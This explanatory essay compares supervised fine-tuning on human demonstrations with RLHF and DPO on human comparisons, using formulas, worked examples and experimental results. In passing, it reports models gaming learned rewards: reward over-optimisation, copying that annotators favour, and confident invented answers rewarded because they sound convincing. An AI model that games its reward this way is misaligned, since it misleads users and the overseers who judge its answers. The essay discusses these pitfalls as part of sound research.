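# Human demonstrations or human comparisons: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback compared

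## Demonstrations, comparisons and how each trains a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of teaching a language model how to respond to people. Both start with a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. A base model has learned a good deal from those documents, but it does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* (2026), a model given a question about the capital of France may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since the first question could plausibly come from a list of quiz questions.

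Human annotators can teach a model the missing habit through demonstrations or comparisons. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man who wants tips for his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. The model has to summarise the post in a line or two. An annotator can write that summary, which is a demonstration, or pick the better of two model-written summaries, which is a comparison. One model summary in the paper mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another adds that this is his first date ever, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous. Choosing between the two takes a few seconds, probably less than writing either.

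Whoever pays the annotators has to decide whether to spend the money on demonstrations, comparisons or both, and if both, which the model should learn from first. Most developers start with demonstrations and move on to comparisons. They have practical reasons for that order, but the question is not settled in theory, and the answer depends partly on how each kind of data changes the model during training.

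### Training on demonstrations

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

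Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the demonstrations. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

averaged over all the demonstrations. The sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the demonstration as a whole. If the model already gave the annotator's next token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at one in a hundred it adds 4.6. The largest costs therefore fall where the annotator wrote something the model did not expect.

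Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss that trained the base model, but the text now consists of prompts followed by good answers. The demonstration is the only response in the formula, so alternatives lose probability only because all the probabilities have to add up to one.

### Turning comparisons into a score

Nobody has vouched for the text in a comparison as good in itself, so the model needs a way to learn from comparisons other than imitation. RLHF in the strict sense first fits a model of people's judgements to the comparisons, then trains the policy to score well on that model. Many writers use the name for any training on comparisons, but "preference fine-tuning" is the clearer term for that.

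The method came from work on game-playing agents and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. They wanted to teach behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to the language model GPT-2. The work on Reddit summaries followed in 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used the method to train InstructGPT, an instruction-following model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

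Ziegler and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because they found in early trials that people had trouble scoring fine distinctions consistently, while comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. They showed each annotator four responses and asked for the best, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. Ouyang and colleagues asked for a full ranking of four to nine responses. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six, so one reading of a prompt yields many comparisons, although comparisons from the same ranking are not independent.

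The next step fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs a score. To connect scores to choices they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

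$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between the two scores is thus the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73 per cent, and a lead of three means 95 per cent. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts who will win. Training chooses the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the response the annotator preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss is

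$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the comparisons.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would change nothing, so a score has no meaning as an absolute grade. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also assumes that people's error rate falls towards zero as the gap in quality widens. Christiano and colleagues thought this was too optimistic, because a tired or hurried annotator sometimes presses the wrong button whatever the clips show, so they added a ten per cent chance of a random answer.

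### Raising the score under a penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why training the policy simply to maximise the reward model's score goes wrong. The policy with the highest expected score always gives the single top-scoring response, so training drives the model towards repeating itself. That would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. Because reward models are imperfect in practice, there is also a danger of reward over-optimisation, where past some point the score keeps rising while people find the responses no better, or worse.

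RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The penalty preserves some variety and keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied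 on it to keep story continuations coherent and on topic, because their annotators judged only how cheerful or vivid the continuations were.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this in a few lines by rewriting the objective as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, so the objective is highest when the divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens only when $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

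The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives response B ten times as often as response A, and A scores two points higher. With $\beta = 2$, the ideal policy still gives B 3.7 times as often as A. With $\beta = 1$, it gives B 1.35 times as often, and with $\beta = 0.5$, it gives A 5.5 times as often as B. With a very large $\beta$ the policy stays almost the same as the reference model, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero the policy comes to give only the top-scoring response. There is no natural value for $\beta$, and Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In some experiments they instead chose a target distance from the reference model and varied $\beta$ during training to reach it, because runs with the same $\beta$ could end up at quite different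 distances.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so reinforcement learning approaches it by trial and error. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, the training program subtracts the penalty, and a small change to the parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. The early work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. A training run may end before the policy reaches $\pi^*$. When Ziegler and colleagues tested PPO on a reward they knew exactly, the policy was still well below the estimated optimum after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

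### Direct preference optimisation

The exact solution also suggests a shortcut. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Write $q_\theta(x,y)$ for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's probability of the same response. What remains is a loss for the policy itself:

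$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log q_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log q_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the comparisons. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It is the reward model's loss with $\beta \log q_\theta$ in place of the score, so a response counts as good to the degree that the policy has made it more likely than the reference model does. Each update pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down, with more force on pairs that the policy currently puts in the wrong order. That weighting matters: when Rafailov and colleagues took it out, the language model could degenerate.

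DPO doesn't require a separate reward model, a reinforcement learning loop or new responses generated during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and steadier training among its advantages. DPO still uses human comparisons, a reference model, the constant $\beta$ and the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people choose. In the ideal case, DPO and RLHF have the same solution. With a limited set of comparisons, their results can differ because a reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen, while DPO trains only on the pairs in the dataset.

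### Whose responses the model learns from

That difference is an instance of a wider one between on-policy training, in which the model learns from responses it has just produced, and off-policy training, in which the responses come from elsewhere. SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy, while PPO is on-policy. DPO in its basic form is off-policy, but if the pairs came from the model that training starts with, they are close to on-policy at first and become less so as the model changes. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) treats the origin of the training responses as the main dividing line among all methods for training a model after its initial training on text prediction.

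Korbak and colleagues describe SFT and RLHF as both reducing a KL divergence between the model's distribution and a target distribution, but averaging over different text. SFT averages over the demonstrations, so it penalises the model for assigning low probability to an annotator's words but does not evaluate what the model would have written itself. RLHF averages over the model's own output, where its characteristic mistakes are. If a model invents a detail in one summary out of five, demonstrations may not directly correct it, because no annotator wrote that detail.

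Human labels can go out of date too, even when the policy trains on fresh responses, because a reward model fitted to judgements of early, clumsy summaries must later score quite different ones. Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting all the labels at the start with collecting them throughout training. Continuous collection gave better summaries but made no difference to the simpler task of writing in a cheerful or vivid style. It also made the software much harder to debug and the annotators' work harder to check, and they concluded that collecting labels in large batches was the sensible compromise.

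### Why demonstrations usually come first

The standard pipeline has three stages. First, annotators write demonstrations, and SFT on these turns the base model into one that answers prompts. Next, annotators compare responses from that model, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons. Finally, PPO trains the policy against the reward model, with the SFT model as both the starting point and the reference. DPO merges the last two stages. Developers can repeat the cycle with comparisons of the improved model's output, although most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were of output from the supervised models.

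Supervised fine-tuning brings a base model to the point where its own samples are worth comparing, which is one reason to start the comparison stage from the SFT model. If only one sample in a thousand answers the question, about one pair in five hundred contains an answer, and annotators spend the rest of their time ranking failures. Practitioners call this a cold start. The same problem appears in the formula for $\pi^*$. If the reference model gives a response a million times less often than its usual one, that response needs a reward about $14\beta$ higher to become equally likely, and a response with probability zero stays at zero. Lambert's *RLHF Book* accordingly treats basic instruction-following as a precondition for most of what comes later, including collecting preference data.

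In the clearest early test, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games using comparisons of short clips, with and without a first stage of imitating human play. Comparisons alone produced no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must find a long sequence of correct moves before scoring, because an agent that wanders at random gives the annotator nothing informative to choose between. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play, but they made performance worse in Enduro, a racing game that the human expert played rather poorly. Most of these runs used a simulated annotator whose choices always matched the game's score. The agents also started with no skill, whereas a base model can already write fluent text, so the result carries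 over to language only in part.

A base model can sometimes do without SFT. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise from 60,000 human labels and no demonstrations, and annotators preferred its summaries to those of a model that had also been through SFT, by 80 to 20 per cent on Reddit posts and 74 to 26 on news articles. This win is less impressive than it looks, because the model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that annotators favoured copying because it is quick to check. Still, the result shows that whether a model needs SFT first depends on the base model and the task. GPT-2 could already produce something like a summary when an article ended with "TL;DR:", which gave training a sufficient starting point.

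When no SFT model is available to serve as the reference for DPO, Rafailov and colleagues make one by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, in effect treating those responses as demonstrations.

Some researchers object to running the stages in sequence. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, argue that this wastes data, because the reward model learns nothing from the demonstrations, and that the reward model ends up scoring text unlike the text it was trained on. They train on demonstrations and comparisons together. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats SFT and reinforcement learning as two ways of estimating the gradient of the same objective, and proposes an algorithm that switches between them according to how well the model is doing.

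### Three meanings of fine-grained control

People often argue that comparisons are worth paying for because they give finer control over a model's behaviour. Whether they do depends on what "finer" means.

It can mean detail per label, and by this measure demonstrations provide much more than comparisons. A demonstration a hundred tokens long specifies a hundred choices, while a comparison is the answer to a single either-or question and carries at most one bit. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

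It can also mean discrimination, the ability to tell two acceptable responses apart. Both model summaries of the beach post are acceptable, but most people would prefer the one that mentions the nerves and the bicycles. A comparison records that preference directly, while demonstrations reveal it only through how often annotators write one way rather than the other.

Training can also aim to suppress a particular unwanted behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should recognise without asserting it in half of its answers. Training on a demonstration of the correct answer lowers the probability of all other answers at once, including the misconception. A comparison in which the misconception loses marks it specifically as the answer to avoid, and the DPO loss contains a term that directly lowers its probability.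 This works only for behaviour that appears in the samples, where an annotator can reject it. The annotator's verdict also applies to the whole response, so rejecting a summary over one invented detail marks down every sentence in it. It takes many such verdicts before the reward model can separate the invented detail from the rest.

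## What a demonstration tells a model and what a comparison tells it

Information theory measures the detail in a label in bits. A label with $n$ equally likely outcomes carries $\log_2 n$ bits, so a choice between two responses carries at most one bit. A full ranking of $K$ responses has $K!$ possible outcomes and carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits, which is 4.6 for four responses and 18.5 for nine. A ranking of nine contains thirty-six pairs, so it carries at most about half a bit per pair. The average is below one bit because an annotator who ranks A above B and B above C has already determined the order of A and C.

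Disagreement lowers these figures. Stiennon and colleagues found that their annotators made the same choice as the researchers 77 per cent of the time. If the researchers were equally likely to prefer either summary, an annotator's choice carries only 0.22 bits of information about theirs.

A demonstration carries more information the less probable it is under the model. If the model gives each of the annotator's tokens a probability of one quarter, each token carries two bits and a forty-token summary carries eighty. Much of that information is about wording, though. If the annotator could have put the same content in a million equally likely ways, about twenty of the eighty bits only identify the wording the annotator chose. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that a longer demonstration contains more information but need not reduce the learner's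 error, because its steps depend on one another.

But a count of bits doesn't show which label does more to improve behaviour. A small example is more useful for that.

### A prompt with three possible responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the model starts by giving them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. People prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time and B to C 70 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two responses' scores is the log-odds that people prefer one to the other, so A scores $\ln 9 = 2.20$ more than B, and B scores $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$ more than C. If C scores zero, B scores 0.85 and A scores 3.04. These scores imply that people would choose A over C about 95 per cent of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

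With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{\text{score}}$, which is 21 for A, 2.33 for B and 1 for C:

$$0.2 \times 21 = 4.20, \qquad 0.5 \times 2.33 = 1.17, \qquad 0.3 \times 1 = 0.30.$$

Dividing by the total of 5.67 gives probabilities of about 0.74 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.05 for C. A was the model's least likely response, and two facts about people's preferences were enough to make it the usual one.

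If the model instead starts with probabilities of 0.0001 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3999 for C, and people's preferences are unchanged, the same calculation raises A to only 0.0012. A, the best response, becomes about twelve times as likely, but the model still gives it only about once in 860 attempts.

Reducing $\beta$ to 0.25 would raise the ideal policy's probability of giving A to about 52 per cent. But a trained policy would reach that figure only if the reward model scored A correctly and training found A, and neither is likely here. Only about one pair of samples in five thousand includes A, so annotators would hardly ever judge it, and reinforcement learning can reinforce A only after the policy has produced it.

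We can calculate the handicap if the model computes its three probabilities from three adjustable numbers, called logits, where a higher logit means a more likely response. Reinforcement learning pushes A's logit up, on average, by A's probability times the amount by which A's score exceeds the policy's average score. This is initially $0.0001 \times 2.54$, or about 0.00025. A demonstration of A pushes the same logit up by one minus A's probability, which is almost 1. For the same step size, the demonstration therefore raises the logit about four thousand times as much.

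Developers can get around the sampling problem by supplying A from elsewhere. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, included human-written reference summaries among those that annotators compared. But someone still has to write A, and the developer could then train on it directly as a demonstration. This is a small example of the cold-start problem, which experiments with fixed annotation budgets measure in real models.

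### Good demonstrations and poor ones

Demonstrations have their own weakness, which appears when annotators don't all write the best response. Suppose they write A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. The average SFT loss is

$$-0.7 \ln p_A - 0.3 \ln p_B,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the model's probabilities for the two responses. It is lowest when $p_A = 0.7$ and $p_B = 0.3$, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave A 95 per cent of the time would please people more, but its loss would be 0.93. Ideal imitation therefore keeps B at 30 per cent however many demonstrations the developer buys, even though nine people in ten would rather have A. Stiennon and colleagues made this one of their objections to supervised training on human summaries: the model has an incentive to reproduce all of them, including the bad ones.

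If the imitating model then becomes the reference model for training on comparisons, with $\beta = 1$ and the same preferences as before, B falls from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent.

| Stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly common at the start | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Ideal policy after comparisons | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| A very rare at the start | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ideal policy after comparisons | 0.0012 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
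| Ideal imitation of annotators who write A 70% and B 30% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Ideal policy when comparisons follow that imitation | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |

Researchers call this kind of imitation mass-covering because the model has to spread its probability over everything the annotators wrote. If it gave B no probability, the SFT loss would be infinite. RLHF averages over the model's own responses, so it penalises omissions less. If its target were also 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B, a policy that dropped B completely would have a divergence of only $\ln(1/0.7) = 0.36$. The divergence would be infinite if the policy gave any probability to C, which the target never contains. Researchers call this kind of training mode-seeking because a policy can do quite well by concentrating on one likely kind of response.

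The direction of the divergence matters only when the model cannot match its target exactly or when training stops early. Otherwise, the model reaches the same target with either direction. In the example, B becomes rare mainly because the comparisons changed the target, and the KL penalty limits this narrowing.

There are simpler ways to deal with poor demonstrations. A developer can throw them out, or have the trained model give its most probable response instead of sampling at random. The imitator in the example would then always answer A. Stiennon and colleagues generated all their final summaries by taking the most probable token at each step, because it worked better than sampling. But the most probable response is only as good as the majority of the demonstrations. If 70 per cent of annotators wrote B, the model would always answer B, while comparisons would still favour A as long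 as people recognised it as better. The same paper notes that searching harder for probable text can also produce repetition.

### Wrong facts, synonyms and rejected responses

Stiennon and colleagues also object that likelihood training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. Suppose an annotator's summary of the Reddit post about cycling to the beach contains the word "cycling", and two models each give that word a probability of one half, so both have a loss of 0.69 on that token. The first model gives the remaining half to "biking" and will be right whichever word it produces, while the second gives it to "driving" and will get the post wrong half the time.

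Many demonstrations would distinguish the two models, because some annotators would write "biking" and none who had read the post would write "driving". The objection is that a model with limited data and capacity gets as much credit for predicting annotators' favourite synonyms as for an equal improvement in predicting facts, and there are a great many synonyms. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) considers a similar complaint, that SFT penalises a model for valid answers that differ from the annotator's. He finds it intuitive but not very convincing, because supervised training works well in practice.

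A single comparison between "biking" and "driving" would settle which word is right, provided that the annotator checked the post. But comparisons also fail to capture how much an error matters, in a different way. In a 2023 talk covered by the technology news site The Decoder, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that a reward model built on rankings gets no effective signal of how much better one answer is than another. A glaring spelling mistake and a glaring medical error could each make a response lose nine times in ten, and the reward model would score them as equally bad unless annotators also compared the two flawed responses directly.

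Goldberg gives more weight to the argument that demonstrations contain no negative feedback. A learner that sees only correct examples depends on the teacher to choose them well, and a careless teacher may leave out the one example that would have ruled out a wrong rule. If the learner can try an answer and be told it is wrong, it can discover such a mistake. Suppose annotators write answers only to sensible questions. Their demonstrations fit both the rule "correct false assumptions" and the rule "play along with any question". Rejecting one answer that plays along with a false premise gives the model evidence against the second rule.

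In the three-response example, with the same logits as before, a demonstration of A lowers the logits of B and C in proportion to their current probabilities, 0.5 and 0.3. B's logit falls more because B is more probable, even though C is the worse response. Direct preference optimisation on a comparison in which A beats C raises A's logit, lowers C's by the same amount and leaves B's unchanged.

A comparison explicitly identifies a response to avoid, which a demonstration does not, but it doesn't fully determine what replaces that response. For a small step from the first set of starting probabilities, C loses 0.27 units of probability for every 0.22 that A gains, and the remaining 0.05 goes to B, which nobody has judged.

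### Exposure bias

During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the annotator's earlier tokens, but when it answers a user, it predicts from its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) observes that even when the model predicts a wrong token in training, the next step starts from the correct one, and draws the strong conclusion that the model never learns to recover from failure.

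A language model can recover from a small error because it rereads its own output as it writes. A calculation that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun implies that long responses will almost always fail. If every token has an independent one per cent chance of a ruinous error, a response of a hundred tokens avoids such an error 37 per cent of the time, and a response of five hundred tokens less than one per cent of the time. The paper rejects the assumption that errors are independent.

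In the standard worst case in imitation learning theory, one early mistake spoils every later step, and the total loss in performance grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues proved that imitation with the SFT loss can avoid this growth under certain conditions, including that the model can represent the expert's behaviour. Their trained agents did as well on long tasks as on short ones. Length also had little effect in simplified tests of language generation, though those results were less clear.

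He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made the most direct measurement on text in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages of 20 to 60 words, some from real articles and some generated by the model. If errors compound, the continuations of real text should be better, and the advantage should grow with the length of the passage. On a standard measure of overlap with real text, the two sets of continuations differed by at most half a per cent at every length. Scrambling the words of the real passages made the continuations 6 to 10 per cent worse, but even then the model often recovered and produced fairly good sentences.

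This is good evidence that a model's prose does not deteriorate as it goes on, but weaker evidence about answers to questions. The model was small by present standards, and a measure of overlap does not detect when a fluent paragraph builds on a false date.

Errors do accumulate in some settings. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) tests a model that generates streams of market messages. The gap between generated and real messages roughly tripled over 500 messages. Continuing the original training on real data did not slow this build-up, but training with a critic that judged whole generated sequences cut it by 26 per cent. The experiment used market messages rather than prose, and the critic was not a person, but it does separate the effect of more imitation from the effect of feedback on the model's own output.

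The experiment also shows why exposure bias is a poor argument for comparisons in particular. On-policy training addresses the problem, but basic DPO does not provide it, and it does not depend on human comparisons. In DAgger, an imitation method that Foster and colleagues discuss, an expert supplies the correct next step at each point the learner reaches. Inverse reinforcement learning can derive a reward from demonstrations and train the model on its own output.

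### Whether imitation teaches a model to invent

Goldberg's main argument concerns questions that a model must answer from memory. Suppose an annotator writes the correct answer to such a question. If the model has the fact, training strengthens a useful habit of retrieving it. If the model lacks the fact, it can either memorise that one answer, which does little to help it answer other questions, or learn to produce a plausible answer whether or not it has the fact. The annotator cannot tell which is happening, because nobody knows exactly which facts the model has. Goldberg concludes that supervised training "teaches the model to lie" and that such questions require reinforcement learning.

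He credits the argument to Schulman, who used the example of asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If a demonstration gives the correct answer, "Solo", a model that has never come across the film learns to guess. A demonstration of "I don't know" teaches a model that does know the answer to withhold it. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao had similarly argued that a model imitating someone better informed will fill the gaps in its knowledge with guesses and then act as confidently as someone who has seen the facts.

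Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested part of this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model thousands of factual questions many times each, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and did worse on other questions as it learned them. When trained only on unknown facts, it reached 37.5 per cent accuracy at the best stopping point and 25.8 per cent after fifty passes through the data. Among facts the base model had reliably known, accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

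Those last figures raise a doubt about the explanation, because a new habit of guessing accounts for inventions about things the model never knew, but not so easily for mistakes about things it did know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the loss in other models and then taught a model the countries of made-up places. Some places had city-like names such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The model knew nothing about either kind, so a habit of answering without knowledge should have done equal harm in both cases. With ten thousand new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points when the made-up places had city-like names and by 2.1 when they had codes. With a million, it fell by 39 points for the city-like names and by no more than 4 for the codes. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts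 do damage mostly by interfering with similar facts the model already stored.

That is convincing about forgetting, but it doesn't refute Goldberg's argument, because Kaplan and colleagues measured errors on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. Goldberg and Schulman were mainly concerned with questions that it never could. Kang, Wallace and colleagues provide better evidence on those in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. When they labelled every question with the correct answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When they labelled unfamiliar questions "I don't know", it increasingly gave that response instead. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, it abstained no more often on hard questions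 than on easy ones. The model had learned to respond to unfamiliar questions in the way its unfamiliar training examples were labelled.

Imitation can teach a model to make things up, as Goldberg says, but it can also teach a model to abstain if the developer first finds out which questions it can already answer. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set that was half unknown facts. With ordinary labels, the model answered every test question and got 43.0 per cent right at the best stopping point. When the label for the unknown facts was "I don't know", it answered 58.7 per cent of the questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 per cent of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 43 to 36 per cent, so the model was abstaining on some questions it would otherwise have got right. Leaving out the unknown facts, or stopping training early,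 avoided most of the forgetting without making the model too cautious.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on Llama 3, describes a similar procedure used in a product. Llama 3 generated factual questions from passages in its own pre-training data and answered each question several times. When its answers were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal, which became training data.

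Reinforcement learning does not automatically stop a model from guessing either. Kang and colleagues gave their models two points for a right answer and deducted three for a wrong one. When abstaining scored zero, answering was the better choice only if the chance of being right exceeded 60 per cent, and the models learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also lost three points, a guess could never score worse than abstaining, and the models learned to guess. Human comparisons do not include such point values. Schulman himself warned that RLHF rewards whatever people find convincing, and an annotator who cannot check a fact may well prefer a confident made-up answer to "I don't know".

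Goldberg points out that reinforcement learning cannot reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it, and suggests teaching the phrase by demonstration first. Schulman likewise would use demonstrations to show a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

The case for reinforcement learning is stronger for long answers. A biography may contain twenty facts, of which the model has learned twelve, and a suitable demonstration would have to include only those twelve. Writing such texts for each model is expensive, whereas a reward can score whatever facts the model produces. Kang and colleagues did this with an automatic fact-checker and found that 47 per cent of the facts in biographies were true after SFT, and 53 per cent after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model. That reward model gave overly high scores to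 claims about things it had not learned. A more conservative reward model, trained on responses from the same base model as the policy, raised the share to 64 per cent. None of these rewards came from human comparisons, so the gain shows what reinforcement learning can do with a fairly reliable way to judge facts.

A reader of Goldberg's post objected that, in the published results for InstructGPT, the supervised models made things up less often than the RLHF models. Those ratings covered tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt. Goldberg's argument does not apply to such tasks, and he expects supervised training to work well on them.

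### Which kind of control each argument supports

If finer control means more detail per label, the arguments favour demonstrations. A demonstration can specify a response that the model almost never gives, which comparisons of the model's own samples cannot do. However, some of the extra detail in a demonstration is wording that nobody cares about.

Comparisons are arguably better than demonstrations for teaching a model to distinguish between acceptable responses. Training on comparisons can make a model give the less preferred response less often than annotators write it, and can penalise a false fact without penalising a synonym. This depends on annotators noticing the difference between responses. Even then, the result reflects how consistently they prefer one response, which may not match how much the difference matters.

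Comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations for suppressing unwanted behaviour when the behaviour appears in the samples and people can recognise it. Exposure bias is another reason to train on the model's own output, whatever the source of the feedback. Invented facts are the hardest case for both kinds of data because the right response depends on which facts the model has learned, and annotators can't see this whether they are writing an answer or choosing between two.

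## Formal results on when comparisons and reinforcement learning should help

The amount of information in a single label does not determine what a model can learn from thousands of them. Theorists have studied this question mainly for comparisons, and most of their results concern how to train a policy from a fixed set of comparisons. RLHF first trains a reward model, a step that DPO skips, and often produces the better policy even though it uses no extra human data.

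### Why the longer route should not help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states the puzzle using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model is a processed form of the comparisons, so it may lose information about people's preferences but cannot gain any. The policy's own responses add none either, because the reward model scores them, not a person.

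They then prove that under ideal conditions both routes lead to the same policy. As in DPO, a policy can double as a reward model, here with the logarithm of a response's probability as its score. Suppose a separate reward model can represent exactly the scoring functions that policies define in this way. Fitting either one to the comparisons is then the same problem with the same best answer, $r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$ for some policy $\pi$. If reinforcement learning maximises this score plus a bonus for variety, its ideal result is

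$$\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)} = \pi(y \mid x),$$

which is the policy that direct training would have found in one step.

The proof requires exact optimisation on both routes and matching sets of scoring functions. When a KL penalty replaces the bonus for variety, the policy must also be able to represent the best possible fit to the comparisons. The proof holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses. A developer can test the conditions indirectly by fitting a reward model and a DPO policy to the same comparisons, then comparing how well they predict choices they were not trained on. If one predicts better, at least one condition has failed.

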